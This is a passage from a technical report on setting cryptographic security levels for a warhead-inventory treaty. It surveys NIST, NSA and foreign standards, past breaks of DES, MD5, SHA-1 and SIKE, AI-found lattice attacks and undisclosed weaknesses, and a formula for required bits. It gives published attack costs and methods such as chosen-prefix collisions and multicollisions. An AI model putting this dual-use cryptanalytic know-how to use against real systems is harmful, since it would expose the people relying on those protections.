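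The rule on legacy use is poorly suited to commitments. Barker and Roginsky advise treating data under a legacy algorithm as no more trustworthy than unprotected data. But a commitment usually still binds its maker if it was published before the collision attack, so a treaty that copied NIST's wording would exclude good evidence.

### Post-quantum categories

For attacks by quantum computers, NIST uses five categories instead of bits. Moody and colleagues explain that nobody can yet predict the cost, speed or memory of these machines well enough to count operations. Each category has a reference task, either finding a key of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the main American cipher, or finding a hash collision:

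| Category | Reference task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find an AES key of 128 bits |
| 2 | Find a collision in a 256-bit hash |
| 3 | Find an AES key of 192 bits |
| 4 | Find a collision in a 384-bit hash |
| 5 | Find an AES key of 256 bits |

A scheme belongs in a category if breaking it takes at least as many resources as the reference task, by every measure that seems relevant.

The comparison depends on how long a quantum computer can run. In its 2022 call for new signature schemes, NIST put the cost of finding a 128-bit AES key at 2^143 ordinary logic gates, which is 2^128 keys at about 2^15 gates each. For a quantum computer the cost is

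2^157 / D quantum gates,

where D is the circuit depth, the longest chain of gates that the attacker can run one after another. The division by D reflects how badly Grover's algorithm spreads over many machines. An attacker who has half as much time needs twice as many gates in total.

NIST considers circuit depths from 2^40 sequential gates, roughly what a quantum computer might run in a year, to 2^96, which would take a millennium on a machine near the physical limits. At a depth of 2^40, the Category 1 key search takes 2^117 gates in total, so an average of 2^77 must run at once. At a depth of 2^64, it takes 2^93 gates. For the Category 2 collision search, NIST knows of no quantum method that does better in practice than a classical one, so it gives only the classical cost of 2^146 gates and ranks Category 2 above Category 1.

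The main drawback of a higher security category is the extra storage it needs. Regenscheid (2026) places two versions of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, in Categories 2 and 5. Their signatures take 2,420 and 4,627 bytes in the final standard. Signing each of the 110 million warhead records would add about 270 GB over 30 years at Category 2 and about 500 GB at Category 5.

### Rules for classified systems

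SP 800-57 and SP 800-131A apply to unclassified information, but a warhead inventory is very highly classified. The NSA sets the American rules for such secrets in its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA). CNSA 2.0 requires 256-bit AES keys, SHA-384 or SHA-512, and the largest versions of ML-DSA and of ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for establishing keys. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

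Valsorda's description of CNSA 2.0 as aiming at 256 bits throughout is true of the keys but not of the hash. SHA-384 gives only 192 bits against collisions, and by Barker and Barker's rule a signature that uses it is also limited to 192 bits. That is still 90 bits more than the national effort can reach. The North Korean escrow uses 256-bit hashes, so it would not meet CNSA 2.0, the standard the United States sets for its own secrets.

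The older CNSA 1.0 is less consistent in strength, combining 256-bit AES keys with 3,072-bit RSA moduli, which NIST rates at 128 bits of security. Garrett points out that in its December advisory the NSA still allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. An official minimum can reflect what is already installed as much as what is safe, but a new treaty has no old equipment to accommodate.

### Other governments' standards

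| Authority | Cipher key | Hash output | Public-key systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, United States | 256 bits | 384 or 512 bits | ML-KEM and ML-DSA at Category 5 |
| BSI, Germany | 128 bits or more | 256 bits or more | RSA from 3,000 bits, curves from 250 |
| ANSSI, France | 128 bits or more | 256 bits or more | RSA from 3,072 bits after 2030, curves from 256 |
| Russia | 256 bits | 256 or 512 bits | Curves of 256 or 512 bits |
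| China | 128 bits | 256 bits | Curve of 256 bits |

The German agency, BSI, aims for at least 120 bits of security, so its RSA and curve sizes are slightly below NIST's. It differs more from the NSA on how to introduce post-quantum methods. BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, generally want each one combined with a conventional method in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both, but the NSA does not require this. Moody and colleagues allow hybrids but warn that the added complexity creates its own risks. For two states that distrust each other's mathematicians, protection against the failure of a single scheme is probably worth some complexity, particularly now that Anthropic has published an attack that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

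In the warhead passport, Perry and Zhukov joined SHA-256 to GOST R 34.11-94, the Russian hash standard that the current one, Streebog, replaced in 2013. In 2008 Florian Mendel and colleagues showed how to find collisions in the older standard with about 2^105 evaluations instead of 2^128, only three bits beyond the national effort. The joined hash is still at least as strong as SHA-256, so the weakness does no harm for now. But Russia would be relying on an American function for most of its protection, which the joined hash was supposed to avoid, so Streebog would be the better choice.

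China's public standards include the cipher SM4, the hash function SM3 and the SM2 signatures, all nominally at 128 bits. Another official standard, SM9, uses pairings on a curve from the same family as BN254 and only two bits longer, so the attack that reduced BN254's security to about 100 bits also works on it. The public standards are for commercial use, and China does not publish the ciphers that protect its state secrets. The table may therefore understate the security level China would demand for a warhead inventory.

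### Working out a level for 2056

The official tables rarely explain why a level should last until a particular year. Lenstra and Verheul calculated it from a starting point and two rates of progress. They took 56 bits as adequate for commerce in 1982, and assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The first assumption adds two thirds of a bit a year, and the second a tenth. The level needed in year y is then

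56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10).

A treaty that ends in 2056 does so 74 years after the 1982 starting point. At 0.767 bits per year, that adds 56.7 bits to the initial 56, giving a level of 112.7, or 113 in whole bits. A hash needs twice as many bits, 226, to resist collisions. For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months, counting from 1999. By 2056 that adds another 38 bits of work, and the number field sieve formula then gives a modulus of about 4,600 bits.

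By this method, 112 bits would be enough until about 2055, yet NIST is retiring it about 25 years earlier. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point. For 2026 the formula gives 90 bits, and 2^90 Bitcoin hashes cost $273 million at December prices. That would deter nearly any company, but an agency with $10 billion could pay for it 36 times.

The method is more useful when it starts from a government's computing power. The national effort can compute 2^102 hashes in 2026. Thirty years of growth at Lenstra and Verheul's rates would add 23 bits, bringing it to 2^125 in 2056, enough for a one in eight chance of finding a 128-bit key. This is probably too pessimistic, since computing prices have halved only about every two years, and conventional chips can become only about 2^14 times more efficient before reaching the limit set by Landauer's principle. Adding 14 bits for efficiency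 and three for a larger budget brings the national effort to 2^119 hashes, which lowers its chance of finding the key to one in 512.

The choice of starting point and rates changes the answer from 113 to 125 bits, and both figures assume no better attack on the cipher or hash. A 256-bit key exceeds both, so the choice between them does not matter for the treaty's long-term secrets.

### What the tables leave out

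None of these authorities lists the number of queries a hash-based proof needs, or rates Poseidon. A reviewer can look up the hash used in a proof's Merkle trees but has to calculate the rest of the proof's security. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its proof system uses only NIST-approved hash functions even if its proofs have only 60 bits of security because they use too few queries.

The guidance also assumes that whoever chooses the algorithm bears the risk. Barker and Roginsky leave the decision about a deprecated algorithm to the owner of the data. In a treaty, the declaring state owns the data, but the inspecting state suffers if the commitments don't bind, so the declaring state might willingly accept the risk of a weak hash. The treaty should therefore require both states to approve every algorithm and every extension of its use. The same applies to setup secrets, because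 a key-length table can give the strength of a curve but doesn't show whether somebody kept the secret numbers used in a Groth16 ceremony.

The guidance may also have been written by the opponent. The June executive order directs NIST to write its post-quantum guidance in consultation with the director of the NSA, and the White House also wants American diplomats to encourage other governments to adopt NIST's algorithms. Both are ordinary policy between allies, but a Russian or Chinese reviewer will remember Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew the number linking them could predict its output after seeing a little of it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports based on Snowden's documents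 said that the NSA had planted the weakness. The generator's curves were of standard size, so checking them against a key-length table would not have revealed the problem.

Russian standards raise similar doubts. Léo Perrin showed in 2019 that a substitution table inside Streebog has a strong hidden structure, although its designers had said they chose it at random. Nobody has turned this into an attack.

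A state can learn something from what its rival uses at home. The NSA protects American secrets with AES-256 and SHA-384, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought China could break them. But the NSA designed SHA-384 and SHA-256 itself, and it might keep using an algorithm with a weakness it believed only it could exploit. A rival has better reason to trust AES and SHA-3, which came out of open international competitions. Neither government designed them (Belgian cryptographers designed AES and helped design SHA-3), and cryptographers in many countries have spent years trying to break them.

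## Adding a margin for better attacks

A treaty partner may know a better attack than any in the official tables, so a designer needs a margin of extra bits between what the partner can compute and the published security level. The history of broken schemes gives some idea of how large the margin should be.

### What attacks have taken from other schemes

The best-measured case is SHA-1, which the NSA designed and NIST published in 1995. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu cut its security against collisions from 80 bits to 69. By 2013 Marc Stevens had described an attack that would need about 2^61 evaluations of the function. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues, some of them at Google, produced the first real collision, using 2^63.1 evaluations. The larger of the attack's two stages would have cost $110,000 on Amazon's cheapest rented machines, or $560,000 at its standard rates.

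The two files they published begin identically and differ only in a short stretch of random-looking data. A cheating state would prefer two declarations that differ from the start, and Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin showed in 2020 how to make them. Their attack accepts any two beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. It took 2^63.4 evaluations, which kept 900 consumer graphics cards running for two months and cost about $75,000. If inspectors had supplied a fresh number a week before the deadline, a state could have finished in time with about 8,000 of the same cards.

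The table compares SHA-1 with other schemes. "Bits left" is the security remaining against the best published attack, and the last column gives the years from the scheme's publication to that attack.

| Scheme | Published | Bits claimed | Bits left | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, key search | 1977 | 56 | 43 | 16 |
| MD5, collisions | 1992 | 64 | 16 | 17 |
| SHA-0, collisions | 1993 | 80 | 34 | 15 |
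| GOST R 34.11-94, collisions | 1994 | 128 | 105 | 14 |
| SHA-1, collisions | 1995 | 80 | 61 | 18 |
| AES-128, key search | 2001 | 128 | 126 | 10 |
| SHA-256, collisions | 2002 | 128 | 128 | No loss in 24 |
| SIKE, smallest version | 2011 | 128 | 35 | 11 |

The DES attack needs 2^43 known messages encrypted with the same key, which hardly any attacker would have. SIKE was a post-quantum key exchange that NIST was considering as a standard until Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. At ten million hashes a second, an hour's work is about 2^35 hashes.

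A margin of 25 bits would have covered the losses of DES, GOST, SHA-1 and AES, but not those of MD5, SHA-0, SIKE or BN254, a curve that lost about 28 bits. The list is biased towards famous failures, and most of the bad ones are early designs, so 25 bits is probably generous for a modern hash function that has had two decades of scrutiny, though it is too little for anything new.

Attacks on hash functions have mostly weakened collision resistance. MD5 collisions now take a fraction of a second to find, but the best published preimage attack on MD5 still needs about 2^123 evaluations, compared with 2^128 for brute force. GOST's preimage resistance fell further, from 256 bits to 192, but breaking it is still far out of reach. In a treaty, the binding property of a hash commitment is therefore likely to weaken long before the hiding property does.

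### How far ahead were the agencies?

Differential cryptanalysis is the clearest example of a secret lead. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes through the cipher's rounds. Some differences come out more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. It broke an 8-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, but breaking the full 16 rounds required 2^47 chosen messages.

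DES held up this well because its designers already knew the attack. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, revealed in 1994 that the team had known about it since 1974 and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept quiet because the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if the attack had been published. The public learned of the attack 16 years after IBM did, and for much of that time critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables.

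The substitution tables in DES offer little special protection against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 and which is the source of the 43 bits in the table. The designers had apparently not thought of this attack, although the NSA may have known about it and not told them.

SHA-0, the first version of SHA-1, gives a shorter estimate of the NSA's lead, about three years. In 1995 the NSA had NIST withdraw SHA-0 and add a single rotation of bits to the way it expands a message, saying only that this corrected a flaw. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a 2^61 attack that worked on SHA-0 but not on SHA-1. Wang's team broke SHA-1 as well ten years after the correction, so the NSA had either missed that later attack or knowingly left SHA-1 open to it.

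The espionage software Flame is an example of a state using such knowledge. Researchers discovered it in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a forged Microsoft certificate that its makers had obtained through an MD5 collision. Stevens had only the forged half of the colliding pair, but a collision attack leaves traces in both halves, and these showed him that the method did not match any published one. Max Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed most of the method and estimated that it took very roughly 2^46 to 2^50 evaluations, compared with about 2^39 for the best published method of the same type.

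Flame's makers had developed their own attack, but it was no better than the academic one. Their certificate dates from February 2010, more than a year after researchers had publicly forged one with MD5. Flame mainly exploited delay, since a Microsoft licensing service was still signing with MD5 six years after Wang's first collisions. Its makers also had to predict the serial number and time the service would put in the certificate. An unpredictable number near the start would have ruined their preparations, which is good evidence for having inspectors supply one.

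Outsiders can measure the agencies' lead only after they have caught up, so the fall in these dates from 16 years to three and then to nothing doesn't establish that the lead is shrinking. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, and that Snowden's documents revealed very little about codebreaking. A designer could reasonably plan for the longest lead on record, 16 years. That much progress on SHA-1 accounted for most of the 19 bits it lost, which again suggests a margin of about 25 bits.

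### The lattice attack of November 2026

AI models have started to find such attacks. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two weeks earlier it had shown the results to several members of a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports their verdict.

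The attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the algebraic structure that makes these lattices efficient. Its running time depends on the degree n, the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had expected the running time of an attack to grow exponentially with n, so quadrupling the degree would give about four times as many bits of security. For a fixed number of components, the new attack takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. The number of bits is then proportional to (log2 n)², which is 64 for n = 256 and 100 for n = 1,024, so quadrupling the degree adds only about 56 percent.

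Growth rates matter little at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is useful only at extremely large degrees, while the standardised schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024. Ryan thinks users who rushed to replace their keys would run a greater risk of making a mistake than those who did nothing.

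ML-KEM and ML-DSA have lost no bits of security so far, but the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether improvements will reach practical sizes. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support. This should help even against the new attack, because the standards reach higher levels by adding components while n stays at 256, and the work the attack requires rises steeply with the number of components.

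Other results are mixed. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its theorems strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". That is a reason not to rely on ML-DSA alone for a treaty meant to last thirty years.

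### The weaknesses nobody will describe

Two days later, on 2 December, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), the NSA and CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) announced something more serious, the undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin reports that the next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said this discovery and the lattice work were "not in the same ballpark".

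By 7 December the public knew the following:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| When? | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding the exact dates |
| Which algorithms? | No official answer |
| Do the attacks need a quantum computer? | No official answer |
| What would an attack cost? | No official answer |
| Do they affect ML-KEM, ML-DSA or NIST's hash-based signatures? | No, according to the companies |

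In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agrees with much of Valsorda's reading of the NSA's list. He adds that AI has probably made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepts RSA.

Later reports disagree about how bad the weaknesses are. Soghoian relays Schneier's remark that a reliable source had told him the curve P-256 was "broken", with the warning that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254 on the same day was much more alarming.

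An attack that removed only some of the bits would be consistent with most of this. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack beats its claimed level, even if the attack needs more computation than anyone has. The national effort can compute 2^102 hashes, or 2^92 additions of points on a curve if each addition takes as much work as 2^10 hashes. An attack would have to remove 36 of P-256's 128 bits of security before the national effort could use it, and 43 bits before the $10 billion agency programme could. P-384 has 192 bits, so it would still have 156 after losing 36. That would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, although the NSA may simply be repeating old guidance.

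The companies' actions are more informative than the official reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. According to Soghoian, NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older public-key systems, so it may replace the dates it set in October.

VandeHei also reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China would steal it. During those months the United States would have had good reason to accept a treaty that relied on the affected algorithms. Soghoian wonders whether the NSA had found the attacks long before, but outsiders cannot tell.

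### Whose constants?

A state may also fear that its rival planted a weakness through the choice of an algorithm's constants, which in many algorithms look arbitrary. In 2014 Ange Albertini, Jean-Philippe Aumasson and colleagues demonstrated this with the hash function SHA-1. They changed about 40 of the 128 bits in its constants and, after a preparatory computation of about 2^48 evaluations, could produce colliding files at will for the modified version.

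NIST's elliptic curves attracted the same suspicion for a quarter of a century. Each curve's coefficients come from hashing a 160-bit seed with SHA-1, so nobody could have chosen the coefficients directly. But the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. If it knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have tried a few billion seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve.

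Anthropic announced on 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Human searchers had been looking for a joke phrase, because an NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from one. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

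This makes a planted weakness much less plausible, because a clock gives few starting values to choose from. If the clock counted whole seconds, for example, a year would give only about 32 million, and a weakness would have to affect roughly one curve in 32 million for a search to find it. But a curve with an honestly chosen seed can still be weak, and less than seven weeks after the seeds were cleared of suspicion, P-256 was in doubt for an unrelated reason.

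Designers often take constants from familiar numbers such as π to show that they had no choice, but they can still choose the number, the hash function and the format. Bernstein, Lange and colleagues showed in 2014 that this freedom can be enough to find a curve with a weakness that occurs in only one curve in a million. Two states can do better if each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and they generate the constants from a hash of the two. A state that saw the other's number first and disliked the result might refuse to reveal its own and ask for another round, so the treaty should count a refusal as a breach.

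### Longer outputs and more rounds

The easiest protection against better attacks is a longer hash. Today the national effort can compute about 2^93 hashes in a week. Adding a 25-bit margin brings the requirement to 118 bits, which a 256-bit hash meets. By 2056 the same effort might compute about 2^110 hashes in a week, which would raise the requirement to 135 bits with the same margin. A treaty that will still be collecting declarations in the 2050s therefore needs either a hash of at least 270 bits, which in practice means 384, or a plan to change functions before then.

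A longer output protects against general searches, but most real attacks exploit the way a function mixes its input. Wang's attack on SHA-1 follows a small difference through the function's 80 steps, and the computation it needs depends on how likely the difference is to change as planned at each step. A longer output from the same weak steps might be almost as easy to break. The number of steps attackers have broken is a better guide to a function's security, and in SHA-1 they have broken all 80. In 2024, the record for a practical collision in SHA-256 was 31 of 64 steps, and researchers had found practical collisions for only 4 of Keccak-256's 24 rounds.

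Some cryptographers think that designers add too much margin. Aumasson argued in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that attacks on well-studied functions hardly advance after the first few years, and that users could safely drop many of the rounds to gain speed. This makes sense for a company that encrypts all its traffic. But a treaty system hashes comparatively little outside its proofs, and its opponent may have attacks missing from the published record on which Aumasson relies. Adding rounds to a standard function is also a bad idea, because the two states would have to write and review their own software. They can instead choose a function that already has many more rounds than known attacks can break.

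### What joining two hashes guarantees

A collision in the warhead passport's joined hash has to be a collision in both the American and the Russian function, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a collision in the stronger of the two. This holds even if one government built a trapdoor into its own function.

Joux showed in 2004 that the joined hash offers far less than the 256 bits of collision security one might expect from its 512-bit length. SHA-256 processes a message in blocks and carries forward a 256-bit internal state. An attacker finds two first blocks that lead to the same state, with about 2^128 evaluations, then two second blocks that also lead to a common state, and so on. After 128 rounds, the attacker can choose either block at every position, which gives 2^128 different messages with the same SHA-256 hash. The rounds take about 128 × 2^128, or 2^135, evaluations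 in total. An ordinary birthday search among these messages will probably find two that also match under the other 256-bit function.

So the second hash adds about seven bits. Even those mostly disappear with GOST R 34.11-94, because the attacker can build the set of messages from GOST collisions instead. Each collision takes 2^105 evaluations with the published attack, so 128 of them take 2^112, and the remaining search in SHA-256 takes roughly 2^128.

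Inspectors could block Joux's method by rejecting any input longer than a few blocks. The method needs messages of at least 128 blocks, or about 8 kilobytes, while a field in the warhead passport takes up a few dozen bytes. Under this limit, an attacker could use the method to build only a handful of matching messages. The two functions together would still be guaranteed only the strength of the stronger one, but the attacker would no longer have a published shortcut against the pair.

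Joining hashes does not improve secrecy and may weaken it, because the inspecting state receives two hashes of the same secret and can attack whichever is easier to invert. Hashing the data with one function and then hashing the result with the other would hide the data as well as the stronger function does, but a collision in the inner function would then let the declaring state cheat. A longer random number is a better way to protect a sealed inventory. If the declaring state adds 768 truly random bits, then for every possible inventory, about 2^256 values of the random number would produce any given 512-bit joined hash. Provided the functions mix their inputs well, even an opponent who could invert both could not tell which inventory was real.

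### Two proofs and renewed commitments

The same idea applies to proofs. A state could prove each claim twice, using systems that depend on different mathematics, and inspectors would accept the claim only if both proofs passed, so a forger would have to break both systems. CIRG recommends such combinations for encryption and signatures. Schneier (2026) notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, which is a reason for caution about switching to a single new scheme.

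Making a second proof takes more time and gives software errors a second chance to leak secrets. If both proofs check the same mistaken rule or open the same weak commitment, both will pass. If each system's mathematics had a 1 in 20 chance of failing during the treaty, and the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 400. But the failures may not be independent, because a good new method of finding attacks can threaten unrelated systems at the same time. In late 2026, the public learned of both AI-found weaknesses in deployed cryptography and an AI-found attack on its intended replacement within a week. Anthropic had a part in both discoveries.

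When a hash function starts to weaken, the states can renew their commitments. Dave Bayer, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed this for digital timestamps in 1993. While the old function is still sound, the owner of a document hashes it with a new function, together with the old timestamp. In a treaty only the declaring state can do this, because the inspectors don't have the contents. If the inspectors hashed the old commitment with a stronger function, any second declaration that matched the old hash would still match. The declaring state must make a new commitment to the contents and prove, without opening either one, that the old and new commitments contain the same data.

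Renewal has to happen before second preimage attacks become feasible, and it can't undo a collision found before the original commitment. A state that used a secret attack in 2026 to prepare two inventories with the same hash can decide in 2036 which one to carry over, and its proof will be valid. Changing functions every five or ten years would protect new declarations but would not fix collisions in older ones.

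Inspectors' one way to catch this afterwards is the method Stevens used on Flame, which detects a collision from a single file. Software based on it now screens files for SHA-1 collisions. If the states kept a record of the known attacks on each function, inspectors could test every declaration when it is opened, including those made before the attack was published. The test detects only families of attack that someone has published by then.

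### What extra bits cannot do

Some critics of large margins argue that extra bits protect against gradual losses but not against a complete break. The break of SIKE supports this argument. Its largest version was designed to match the strength of a 256-bit AES key, 128 bits more than the smallest. Castryck and Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour and the largest in less than 21 hours, so the extra 128 bits added only a little over four bits of security in practice.

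By contrast, the hash functions SHA-1 and MD5 weakened over years. Twelve years passed between Wang's attack on SHA-1 and the first real collision, and researchers found weaknesses in MD5 in 1993 and 1996 before breaking it in 2004. In such cases, extra bits would have given users more time to move. Refuting the conjecture about proof systems lowered security by only about two bits for one typical set of parameters. If Valsorda and Bellovin read the NSA's list correctly, P-384 users now get some benefit from its larger size.

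A designer can't know which kind of failure will come, but the structure of a scheme gives some indication. SIKE users had to publish extra information about their secrets to complete the key exchange, and the attack used that information to recover the secrets. Elliptic curves and structured lattices also have a lot of algebraic structure, in which somebody may find a shortcut that works at every key size. Hash functions such as SHA-256 have much less, and attacks on them have usually advanced a few steps at a time. Extra bits are therefore more useful in hashes and secret keys, where they add only a few bytes, than in public-key systems, where adding a second scheme of a different kind helps more.

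Evidence of failed attacks would help states decide how much margin a scheme needs. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems their models attacked without success and how much effort they spent. Two states negotiating a treaty could use their own AI models to attack the proposed algorithms before signing. Each would have a reason to hide a success, so they should also pay outside cryptographers in several countries to attempt the same attacks and publish the results.

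## Setting the parameters for a treaty: a worked example

Perry and Zhukov's warhead system can serve as a test case because they give its workload but leave its security level open. They assume 10,000 updates a day for 30 years. Each update comes with a proof, so the two states would exchange about 110 million proofs, or roughly 2^27, between 2026 and 2056.

### The rule

A reviewer can find the security level each part of the system needs by adding five numbers:

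required bits = W + G + T + P + M

- **W, work:** the logarithm of the operations the opponent can buy at today's prices in the time available. This is 102 for the $1 trillion national effort and 95 for the $10 billion agency programme, or 93 and 87 if they have only a week.
- **G, growth:** the increase in that number over the treaty's life. Up to 2056 it is 17 bits, 14 for cheaper hashing and three for larger budgets.
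- **T, targets:** the logarithm of the number of targets that one search covers. It is 27 if any of the 2^27 records would do, and zero if each record needs its own search.
- **P, probability:** the chance of success that the treaty tolerates. One in a million is 20 bits.
- **M, margin:** an allowance for better attacks. It is 25 bits for a well-studied hash function or cipher, and zero for a level that follows from a theorem.

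The calculation counts work in Bitcoin hashes and ignores differences of one bit between similar operations. Adding all of G to W assumes the worst case, in which the opponent saves its whole budget until 2056 and spends it at that year's prices.

Collisions need a different formula because the chance of finding one grows with the square of the work. After q evaluations of an n-bit hash, the chance is about q² / 2^(n+1). The hash therefore needs a length of

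n = 2 × (W + G + M) + P − 1.

The rule gives sensible answers in two simple cases. Each attempt at a forgery takes about two hashes, so the agency programme can make about 2^94 attempts today. It can therefore forge an 80-bit proof at will, and has about one chance in 60 of forging a 100-bit proof. If its budget stays flat until 2056, the national effort will be able to compute 2^116 hashes. Vendors would describe both a 256-bit hash and a 128-bit proof as having "128-bit security", but the national effort's chance of finding a collision in the hash will be 2^−25, or one in 34 million, while its chance of forging the proof will be 2^−12, or one in 4,096.

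The table applies the rule to each attack up to 2056. For collisions, the P column is 9.5 because the tolerated chance counts only half as much, and the hash length is twice the total.

| Attack | W | G | T | P | M | National effort | Agency programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged proof, no deadline | 102 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 139 | 132 |
| Forged proof, one week | 93 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 130 | 124 |
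| Collision, one week | 93 | 17 | 0 | 9.5 | 25 | 144.5 (289-bit hash) | 138.5 (277-bit hash) |
| Preimage of any sealed record | 102 | 17 | 27 | 20 | 25 | 191 | 184 |
| Long-term key | 102 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 164 | 157 |
| Setup secret | 102 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 164 | 157 |

### Forged proofs

The number of proofs does not appear in the first two rows because a cheater who retries in private works on one proof at a time.

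The zero margin is valid only if the security level follows from a theorem. If the level is conjectured, the margin has to cover the possibility that the conjecture is false. At code rate 1/2, a query that provides one bit of security under the old conjecture is proven to provide only 0.415 bits. A designer who allowed for that difference would need about as many queries as the proven analysis requires, so it is simpler to use the proven level from the start.

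A proof only has to be secure until inspectors accept it, so the states can raise the security level during the treaty. Over the first ten years, hashing should become about five bits cheaper and budgets should grow by about one bit. Resisting a national effort would then require 102 + 6 + 20 = 128 bits, even with no deadline, so a proven 128-bit system would last until 2036. After that, the states would need either about 140 bits or a fresh number from the inspectors to limit the time for each forgery. Allowing a day instead of a week would reduce the requirement by another 2.8 bits.

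If inspectors choose the questions live, the cheater's computers no longer help, so W, G and M drop out of the calculation and the number of proofs matters instead. Even if all 2^27 proofs were false, 27 + 20 = 47 bits would keep the chance that any of them passed below one in a million. This lower level applies only to the stage at which inspectors choose the questions, and earlier stages still need the full level.

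A tolerance of one in a million is strict for this attack, because one forged proof hides only one record. A treaty that accepted one chance in a thousand could use ten fewer bits.

### Collisions

A 256-bit hash is just long enough on the day the treaty starts, when the national effort requires 2 × (93 + 25) + 19 = 255 bits. Growth adds about one bit a year to the required length, so the hash would fall short almost at once and would be 33 bits too short by 2056. It would also be too short against the smaller opponent, the agency programme, which requires 277 bits by then.

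Without the margin for better attacks, withstanding the national effort in 2056 would require only a 239-bit hash, so SHA-256 would be enough. A reviewer who believes that nobody will improve on generic collision search against SHA-256 can reasonably keep it. The full function has gone 24 years without a break, which supports that view. But a longer hash adds so little overhead that there is hardly any reason to take the chance.

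The next standard length, 384 bits, is enough even if the inspectors supply no fresh number, as in the published warhead design. Omitting that number raises the requirement to 307 bits. Perry and Zhukov say that the later Russian standard can easily replace the older one in their prototype, which they used because reference implementations of it were available. Joining SHA-384 to the 512-bit version of Streebog would add 48 bytes to each commitment, or 5.3 GB over the life of the treaty.

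### Preimages and long-term keys

The inspecting state attacks secrecy by guessing the random values that protect each field. If many records contain the same entry, the state can test each guess against all of them at once, so the random values need 191 bits. Including a unique record number in every hash prevents this, which removes the 27 bits added for multiple targets and reduces the requirement to 164 bits.

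Using 128-bit random values would be a serious mistake in a system without record numbers. By 2056 the national effort could make 2^119 guesses. If all 2^27 records had the same entry in one field, those guesses would open, on average, 2^(119 + 27 − 128) of them, or about 262,000. With 256-bit random values, the chance of opening even one would be about 2^−110.

Each state also derives its random values from one long-term key, which needs 164 bits by the same rule. A 128-bit key would give the national effort one chance in 512 of reading the entire archive. A 256-bit key is 92 bits longer than required, which is useful because warhead designs and deployment habits may stay secret long after the treaty ends. The declaring state can also try to find a second preimage of a record it has already published, but any hash long enough to resist collisions is more than long enough to resist this attack.

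### The setup secret

Groth16 fails this test because its setup secret needs 164 bits of protection until 2056. Even before the warnings of December 2026, the published estimates for BLS12-381 were 117 to 126 bits. BN254 had about 100 bits, which is already within reach of the national effort.

The real figures are probably lower. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) reports that when the foundation warned about BN254, it advised Tornado Cash depositors to withdraw "over coming weeks" without rushing. The foundation may therefore not expect attackers to have a cheap method yet, but a treaty partner would have more money to spend on an attack than most thieves.

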